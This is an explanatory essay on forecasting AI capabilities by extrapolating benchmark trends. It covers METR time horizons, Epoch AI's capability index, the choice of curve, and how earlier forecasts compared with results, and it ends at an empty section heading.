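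Most charts of AI progress have release dates on the horizontal axis, and the main alternative is training compute. A chart against compute shows how much ability developers get from a given amount of calculation, so it could help predict what would happen if they stopped spending more on computers. However, developers rarely publish their compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Predicting a date from such a chart also requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow, and errors in that forecast add to the errors in the fitted line.

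GPT-5 fits poorly on such a chart. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released five months earlier, but it scored 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 is a reasoning model. Total training compute doesn't show what kind of training a developer used it for, or how long the model thinks before it answers.

A line fitted to scores against release dates combines the effects of compute, training methods, data and money. It can't show which of them matters most, and extending it means assuming that together they will keep raising scores as they have in the past. Release dates are still usually the better choice for forecasting when models will reach human level, because the line then gives a date directly.

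### Which models to include

A forecaster can fit the line to all models or only to those that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI's table lists 12 models released in July 2026, with ECI scores from 145.2 to 161.6. All scored below the record of 162.5 held by Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Their average was about 8 points below the record, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

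A line through all models therefore reaches human level later than a line through only the record-setting models. The slope of the all-model line also depends on how many small, cheap models companies release. That line may suit a forecast of what a typical new model can do, but the record-setting models are better for forecasting when any model will match people.

Record scores have their own upward bias, because a model can set a record partly by luck. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5's score is 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the previous record of 161.7, set by GPT-5.5 Pro. More frequent model releases create more chances for a lucky record.

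Including unreleased models can also change the slope. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

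An unreleased model has no release date, so a forecaster has to plot it at some other date, such as the day Anthropic finished or tested it. The older models need the same kind of date, or the newest points will be too far left and the line will be too steep at the end.

### Where the line starts

Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 6-point rate depends heavily on its starting date.

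GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. Nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus set the next record for models without reasoning at 126.5, and GPT-4.5 raised it to 137.6 in February 2025. The record rose by 0.3 points in the first year and 11.1 points in the second. A forecaster who started the line at Claude 3 Opus would conclude that models without reasoning had improved almost as fast as reasoning models did later.

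The standstill in the first year may be a measurement error, since GPT-4's 90% range runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If it was real, the 6 points a year are an average of two very different years. METR has a similar reservation about its study of Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

A forecaster who fits the line from an early starting date has more scores to use, but must assume that the same process produced all of them. Starting later makes the line reflect current conditions more closely, but a few unusual models can then change its slope.

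### The time-horizon record

The starting date affects the trend in METR's time horizon even more. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The following January, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and gave three doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Range | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
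| 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |

The first row, METR's seven-month trend, still uses the old estimates for pre-2023 models, and its range comes from the old tasks. METR gives no range for the last row, which is based on the fewest models.

The choice of tasks also affected the trend. METR had expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one. The two figures come from slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks they differ mainly because the new tasks have a somewhat different mix of difficulty. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper.

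These are some of the models on the newer tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
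| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), and the other rows come from METR's January figures. METR corrected a calculation error in March, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is now slightly under five hours.

Lines that start in 2023 or early 2024 may also be too steep because of the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4 was in that stretch in 2023, and o1 had passed it by December 2024, with a horizon of about 40 minutes by Lee's account. But the easy stretch can't fully explain the fast growth, because growth was also fast beyond it. From o1's 40 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon doubled 4.2 times in under 14 months, or about once every 100 days.

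METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

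Press accounts give a doubling time of 3.6 months for the update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes this figure to the news site The Information and reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The new doubling time of about 110 days is longer than the 89 days in METR's January table, but the tasks changed again, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed. The two reported figures are reasonably consistent. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, or about once every four months.

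### Three curves for one exam

The next choice is the type of curve. Suppose the best score on an exam rises from 20% to 50% in a year, and experts score 90%. The forecaster wants to know how much longer it will take to reach the expert score.

- **A straight line** rises by 30 points a year. It has 40 points to go, which takes 1.3 years.
- **A logistic curve** is S-shaped, and becomes a straight line when the scores are in log-odds. These rise from −1.39 to 0 in the first year. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and at 1.39 a year that takes 1.6 years.
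- **A logistic curve with a ceiling of 95%** allows for faults in 5% of the questions. The forecaster first divides each score by 0.95, which turns 20%, 50% and 90% into about 21%, 53% and 95%. The log-odds are then −1.32, 0.11 and 2.89. They rise by 1.43 a year and have 2.78 to go, which takes about 2.0 years.

The third result depends on a good estimate of the ceiling. Lee estimates that around 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, which would make the ceiling in the example 93.5% and the wait 2.2 years.

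All three curves pass exactly through both scores, so the data can't show which one is right. Another test a year later would hardly help, because the straight line and the plain logistic curve both predict exactly 80%, and the curve with a ceiling predicts 78%. If the exam has 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is larger than the 2-point gap between the predictions. The curves separate clearly only in the last few months before the straight line reaches the expert score.

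Luck in the first two scores matters about as much as the choice of curve. On 200 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points at 20% and 3.5 points at 50%. Errors only slightly larger than these change the projection considerably. If the model's true scores were 17% and 54%, the plain logistic curve would reach 90% after 1.2 years instead of 1.6. If they were 23% and 46%, it would take 2.2 years.

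### Growth without a maximum score

A measure such as the time horizon has no maximum score, but its growth can still speed up or slow down. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the last, perhaps because AI helps develop its successors. On a flattening curve, each doubling takes longer, because progress is approaching a limit or the inputs are growing more slowly.

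METR explains why it uses an exponential on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it tracks the results. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the level at which growth stops.

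That is a good reason not to estimate a limit from these data, but it doesn't show that no limit exists. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and will never exceed 200 hours. On a logistic curve with that limit, growth at 16 hours is 8% slower than it was at the start, so a doubling time that began at 3.6 months would now be 3.9 months. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is far too wide to detect a change this small with.

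### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted scores they had not seen. It used four measures of ability:

- the ECI, with data back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and school contest problems
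- an index from WeirdML V2, a coding test in which a model has five attempts to submit a working program and can't use outside tools

Epoch AI built the last two indexes with item response theory, as it did the ECI. It then fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The rate never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own starting level and rate |
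| A line with at most one bend | The rate may change once, at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | The rate increases, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The rate increases by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate increases in proportion to a power of time |
| Exponential | The rate increases by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The measure reaches infinity on a definite date |

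For METR's data, these descriptions apply to the logarithm of the horizon. So a straight line means the horizon itself grows exponentially, and the "exponential" curve means the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

The comparison used expanding windows, which imitate the position of a forecaster who doesn't know the future. For METR's horizons, the procedure went as follows:

1. Fit every curve to the data up to January 2024.
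2. Use each curve to predict the later results, and record the errors.
3. Add the next result to the data, fit the curves again, and make new predictions.
4. Repeat until the data run out, then average the errors of each curve.

The other measures had later first cut-offs, from June 2024 for the ECI to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI squared the errors, averaged the squares and took the square root, so errors of 1, 2 and 3 points give about 2.2. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. This test is stricter than comparing how well the curves fit past scores, because a flexible curve can fit those scores closely and still predict badly.

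Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that the result didn't depend on the choice of models. The first version included only models that set a record, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best available score on each day. The fourth did the same but joined successive records with straight lines, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

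The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 on. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. However, several curves with a steadily increasing rate did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI checked whether another curve would predict best if it left out single results or blocks of 10% of the daily data. It concludes that the data can't determine an exact growth rate.

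WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's limit on attempts and tools makes it unlike the work developers have recently trained models to do. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of slope.

This is better evidence of an acceleration than Ho and colleagues had, since their method often detected one in simulated data that contained none. But the three measures that agree are not independent, because they all concentrate on programming and mathematics, and the ECI includes mathematics tests too. Lewis's objection about the mix of tests therefore still applies. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

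Forecasters also couldn't have used the winning curve as a warning in June 2024, because they couldn't have drawn a line for reasoning models before the first public one came out that September. They can extend that line now, but it won't show when another change of method will start a new one. None of the smooth curves in the comparison could level off, so only the separate lines and the line with a bend could have shown a slowdown.

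The two ECI lines give very different forecasts. A gain of ten points takes about nine months at 14 points a year and 20 months at 6 points a year. Extended to early September, the faster line gives about 165 for the best model. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166. This close match is weak evidence for the faster line, though, because it is a single result only a few months after the June record. An overall score can also hide differences between fields. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics tests, but its 164 on the software tests was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

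### From 16 hours to a working month

Time horizons allow a forecast in more familiar units. Suppose the question is when models will complete half of the tasks that take a person a working month. A working year of 2,000 hours has about 167 hours a month. The forecaster can start from 16 hours, which METR gave in May 2026 as the longest horizon its tasks could measure reliably. It added this warning together with a result for Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes

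log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings.

The alternative is to start from the 40-hour week reported for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves 2.1 doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours (spring 2026) | From 40 hours (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months |

Either of the two faster rates gives a date in the first half of 2027 from both starting points. The slow rate gives spring 2028 from the first starting point and November 2027 from the second. The second date is earlier because the horizon appears to have grown faster over the summer than the slow rate assumes, though the results come from different sets of tasks and are hard to compare. In April, Lee used a similar rate, with a doubling every six or seven months, and expected week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028.

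The type of curve can matter as much as the rate. With an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would take 12 months to grow from 16 to 167 hours on a plain exponential, but 21 months on a curve that levels off at 200 hours. A limit of 1,000 hours would delay it by less than a month compared with the exponential. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the same growth would take 11 months. This curve stays close to the exponential at first, but infinitely many of its doublings fit into 36 months, so it predicts an infinite horizon after three years. That is a good reason not to extend such a curve very far.

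A forecaster can check the rate with the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the rule gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The writer Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index in a similar way and estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, close to the working week reported for METR's update. Naam cites these estimates to criticise them, because he thinks they greatly overstate what models can do in real work.

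### How wide the range should be

The starting level is at least as uncertain as the rate. Claude Opus 4.6's range of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying in an interview that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was.

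Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks by January and relied on estimates for the rest.

A line through many models averages out some of these errors, but not errors that affect every model in the same way. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, all the horizons would be too. The doubling time would still be right, but the forecast date for reaching a horizon of one working month would be one doubling time too early.

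*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post that reanalyses METR's data, found the doubling time much more stable than the horizons. Its variations all changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the post could not test, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and that could change the doubling time as well.

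Some forecasters widen their range by judgement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes a forecast she made when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, and gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. Her range therefore reflected doubt about which trend to use as well as the scatter of the points around one line.

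The central estimate for reaching a horizon of one working month is April 2027, based on a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the true horizon is longer by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) and doubles every 89 days, models reached a working month in November 2026. If it is shorter by the same factor and doubles every seven months, they will reach it in July 2028. Even this range assumes exponential growth and a success rate of only 50%. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, so reaching a working month at 80% would take another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or seven to nine months at the central rate.

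## How earlier projections turned out

It is too early to check the April 2027 estimate, but forecasters have been extending AI benchmark trends since 2020, and many of their predictions can now be checked. Researchers have also backtested some methods on older scores.

### Finnveden's line through GPT-3

In 2020, Lukas Finnveden extended GPT-3's benchmark results to larger models. OpenAI had tested eight versions of different sizes, but he couldn't simply plot their scores against size. OpenAI had trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), far more than the small versions needed. This made the small versions look too good beside the largest one. He took a longer route:

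1. He corrected each score for guessing and for his estimate of the highest possible score.
2. He averaged the scores within 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and then averaged the categories.
3. He plotted the results against each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves.
4. He used scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to model size and training data, to estimate how much compute a lower loss would take.

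The second step removed a false signal. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, over twice as many as the average category, and its scores jumped at the largest model size. When every benchmark counted equally, overall progress seemed to accelerate sharply, mostly because of arithmetic.

Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times more compute, and more likely 100,000 to a million times. The larger amounts would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He expected better hardware and software to reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

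He later added newer models to the chart. Google's PaLM (2022) and PaLM-2 (2023) landed close to the extended curves, although he relied on leaked figures for PaLM-2's size and training data. GPT-4 used roughly 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, and its average score was also on the trend. It did better than expected on grade-school science questions and worse on two tests of reading and pronoun resolution. The GPT-4 comparison is a weak check because OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks.

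The estimate of the compute needed held up less well. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a new scaling law, known as Chinchilla:

reducible loss = 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and reducible loss is the part that better training could remove. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.25. Most of its reducible loss therefore came from too little text, and developers could reach the same loss more cheaply with smaller models and more text. When Finnveden switched to this formula, the same GPT-3 scores implied faster progress. His error was in the price of a lower loss, which no chart of benchmark scores could have shown him.

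### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the MATH test, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters had to predict the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. These were the first results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
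|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast.

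The MATH result depended partly on timing. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the forecast came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had published a day later. The forecasters were still wrong about the following years, but the score on a single date is a poor test of a forecast when scores move in jumps.

The small prizes, about $80 per participant for each benchmark, could explain the miss, as could Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, whose software had no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2026.

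A better explanation is probably that everyone had very little data. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and all had scored close to zero. Fast early progress on other tests could have served as a warning. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older reading test, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

The second round went better for some forecasters. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) gives the records for June 2023 as 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution he had published in July 2022, so he had been slightly too optimistic, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus did about as well.

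Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU again. Their median forecast in summer 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt noted then that a combination of two existing models would already score 74.2%. One participant suspected that uninformed forecasters stayed close to the current record because Hypermind displayed it.

General forecasting skill didn't make up for not knowing recent AI news. In a 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record on other subjects, at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024. They had overlooked Minerva, and models passed 55% by June 2023. The tournament's AI experts did better, perhaps only because they had heard of Minerva in time. Steinhardt ranks the AI experts above the superforecasters, but he bases his ranking on two benchmarks and places himself near the top.

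Whether a forecast was right can also depend on the question's rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also included a method that scored about ten points higher, but that result didn't count because the method used training data that the rules excluded.

### A miss near the top of the scale

Before GPT-4 came out, one forecaster estimated its loss and used that to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU. The actual score was 86.4%. The forecaster called the prediction fairly accurate because it was only 8.1% below the result. A critic replied that the prediction looks much worse as an error rate. It implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the actual 13.6%.

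The critic's measure is more useful for forecasting human-level performance. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts score 89.8%, an error rate of 10.2%. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would make twice as many errors as the experts, but it made only a third more. The relative gap between forecast and result is wider if faulty questions are excluded. If 6.5% of the questions are faulty, as Lee estimates, and a model gets all of those wrong, the forecast rate of avoidable errors was 14.1% and the actual rate was 7.1%, about half.

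The forecast was too low by 0.50 in log-odds. That is the same size of error as predicting 50% on another test when the result is 62%, which few people would call fairly accurate.

### How far ahead backtests work

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far one can extrapolate from small models to large ones. They used Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers had saved many versions during training. The task was grade-school maths problems. They hid the most expensive version, fitted the following curve to cheaper ones, and used it to predict the hidden result:

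−ln(success rate) = *E* + *A* ÷ compute^*α*,

where *E*, *A* and *α* are constants that they estimated from the data.

The predictions were reliable only if the largest version in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the hidden version's compute. Within that limit, the left-hand side of the equation was typically off by about 10%. An error of that size would turn a true success rate of 5% into a prediction of 3.7% or 6.7%. With a bigger gap in compute, the errors grew and the constants became unstable.

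A hundredfold gap is about three years of progress if compute keeps growing as fast as it did between 2010 and 2024. That is only a rough guide for today's forecasts, because Pythia's models are small and old. The estimate also depends on developers continuing to train models the same way.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training methods change. They used data on thousands of models that anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to the compute used for initial training, with 98% of the models scoring below it. They then checked whether 98% of the models released over the next few months also scored below the curve.

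On four benchmarks, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU, the share of newer models that did not beat the curve stayed within two points of 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, too many newer models beat it. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the best score on those problems rose from 3% to 94% between the start and the end of the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on the harder MMLU. A forecaster who looked only at compute would have predicted scores reasonably well on the harder MMLU but very badly on MATH.

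The four stable results are less impressive than they sound, because Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only on amounts of compute it already covered, and mostly just one quarter ahead. Across all six benchmarks, the curves' average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

A close fit to early scores also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on ten benchmarks, using early versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its scores after about 18 times as much training.

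- **An S-shaped curve against training steps**, a method they attribute to a 2024 study by Owen, was off by 5.5 points on average. Its errors ranged from almost nothing on one benchmark to 12.9 points on another.
- **A curve based on loss** was off by 5.9 points on average. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it overshot by about 9 points.
- **Their own method**, which measures how well the model predicts each token of a written solution, was off by 2.4 points.

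All three curves explained over 90% of the variation in the early HellaSwag scores. Patel and colleagues' method looks promising, but this comparison covers only one training run, and they haven't tried the extrapolation on hard reasoning tests.

According to Ho and colleagues, Owen's study also found that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. MATH scores had not yet reached that part in 2021.

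### Forecasts for 2025 and after

In another survey, forecasters predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
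| Cybench (security puzzles) | – | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI considers the forecasts good overall, except for Cybench. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the reported result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to 12.6 percentage points. In log-odds, the forecasts were too low by 1.03 for Cybench, 0.57 for OSWorld and 0.03 for FrontierMath.

The FrontierMath forecast had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open. Anyone who answered after the announcement had already seen the largest jump of the period and only had to predict the rise from 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an interim review, reports that later answers were generally more bullish.

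Forecasts of the time horizon for 2026 went out of date even faster. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that this already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. If the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra is right, then with over three months of the year left, the horizon had already reached the level she gave only a 20% chance of exceeding. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so part of the gap between forecast and result may be due to the new tasks.

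Cotra had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, a prediction that is harder to judge than a forecast of a benchmark score. She first decided that it had failed, then found the case more ambiguous.

The longest of these projections has not yet reached its end date. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). They projected that at this rate the best models would reach about 4.4 units in October 2028, which they converted into a time horizon of 17 weeks (range 2.6 to 30 weeks).

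One of these units is about 23 points on the published ECI, judging by the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales. The projected rise is therefore roughly 12.5 points a year, to an ECI of about 190 in October 2028. The projection for September 2026 is 164, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. That puts progress about two months ahead of the projection, but a two-point difference is well within the error of a single model's score.

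Ho and colleagues used the same method to fit a line to data up to the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose a cutoff just before the shift to reasoning models, and every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model. This was a hard test for a straight line, and it did fairly well. The underestimate also fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models need a separate trend line.

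### Which way forecasts miss

Nine of these cases have both a single forecast score and a result: the first four from the contest, Hypermind's second MMLU forecast, the GPT-4 forecast and the three from the 2025 survey. Models beat the forecast in eight of the nine, though only narrowly on FrontierMath. Cotra's horizon forecast and the 2024 backtest were also too low.

This is weaker evidence of a general bias than it looks, because three of the nine cases concern MMLU and forecasters tend to pick tests on which they expect progress. An earlier review of AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs that forecasters had instead expected too much progress.

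Some forecasts overestimated progress. Progress on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures was slower than predicted, GPT-4 fell below Finnveden's curves on two of four benchmarks, and Phan and colleagues' forecast for Humanity's Last Exam was slightly too optimistic. But most of the large errors were underestimates, and the largest were on mathematics and multi-step tasks. Developers had new training methods for these tasks, and scores on them could rise from near zero in a single release.

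Forecasters sometimes corrected their estimates, but not by enough. After results on the MATH benchmark surprised them in 2022, Metaculus's estimate for the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from ten years away to seven, or about 2029. A Google system reached a gold-medal score in 2025, although the Metaculus question may have had stricter conditions.

If a forecast assumes the wrong growth rate, its error grows quickly over time. Suppose a forecaster expects the time horizon to double every seven months and it actually doubles every four. After one year, the true horizon is 2.4 times the forecast, and after three years it is 14 times. The level forecast for the end of the third year arrives 15 months early. An error in the starting level does less harm over long periods because it shifts every forecast date by the same amount.

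Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tests because some of the errors cancel out. GPT-4's average was on Finnveden's trend even though three of its four scores were not. If ten benchmarks have independent errors of 6 points each, the error of their average is only about 2 points. But an advance that raises all ten scores by 5 points also raises the average by 5, and reasoning models seem to have raised scores on many tests at once.

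An accurate average also doesn't show when models will reach human level on any one test. Predicting when models will match professional translators, for example, still requires forecasting translation scores, and forecasts for single tests have larger errors.

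## Whether the trend will last and carry over to real work

Forecasters who extend a benchmark trend assume that whatever raised past scores will keep raising them at about the same rate. If they use the result to predict when AI can do a job, they also assume that higher scores mean more useful work. Either assumption can fail without the other. Scores could keep rising while companies get little more done, or they could level off while companies get more done by learning to use existing models better.

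### Four sources of past progress

Developers have raised scores in four main ways: more training compute, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the two together multiply "effective compute" by about 12.7 a year. If ability rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, about 59% of the trend comes from compute and 41% from algorithms. On that assumption, progress would fall to about two fifths of its former rate if training compute stopped growing. It could fall further, because researchers need compute to try out new algorithms.

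The compute used for reinforcement learning grew much faster at first because it started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, its share can grow tenfold twice before it reaches 100%. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that this point might be about a year away. The ECI was still rising at its usual rate in September 2026, so either the limit came later or something else compensated for it.

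More computation per answer has the poorest returns of the four, at least on the one test with clear figures. ARC Prize reported that the o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 76% to 88% when it used 172 times as much computation. That is a gain of 0.84 in log-odds, or about 0.11 per doubling.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) doubts that reinforcement learning produces general ability. Companies now build practice environments to train AI models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel, and they pay doctors and other experts to write examples. People don't need a training phase for each program they might use. If AI models were close to learning like people, he argues, companies wouldn't need to teach them these skills in advance.

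He partly accepts the reply that a developer can teach a common skill once and share it with every copy of the model. If he is right, scores will probably keep rising on the skills developers pay to train and may rise more slowly on others. WeirdML, the coding test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, fits this pattern, but it is only one test.

### Money, power, chips and data

Cost is the clearest long-term limit. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. At the same rate, one training run would cost about $14 billion in 2030 and over $1 trillion in 2035. Long before then, developers would have to show a return on that money, get more from each dollar or slow down.

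The supply of power and chips is a nearer constraint. In another analysis, from 2024, Epoch AI judged it the tightest limit on training runs, but found that a run with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would be feasible by 2030. At four- to fivefold growth a year, compute takes six to seven years to increase 10,000-fold, so the trend could last until about 2030. Epoch AI also expected developers to use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Model-written text and problems with checkable answers can replace some of that text.

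These estimates suggest that physical limits are a serious problem for a forecast to 2035 but a much smaller one for the April 2027 estimate of a working-month horizon. The estimates are two years old, and companies' plans have changed since.

### METR's study at Anthropic

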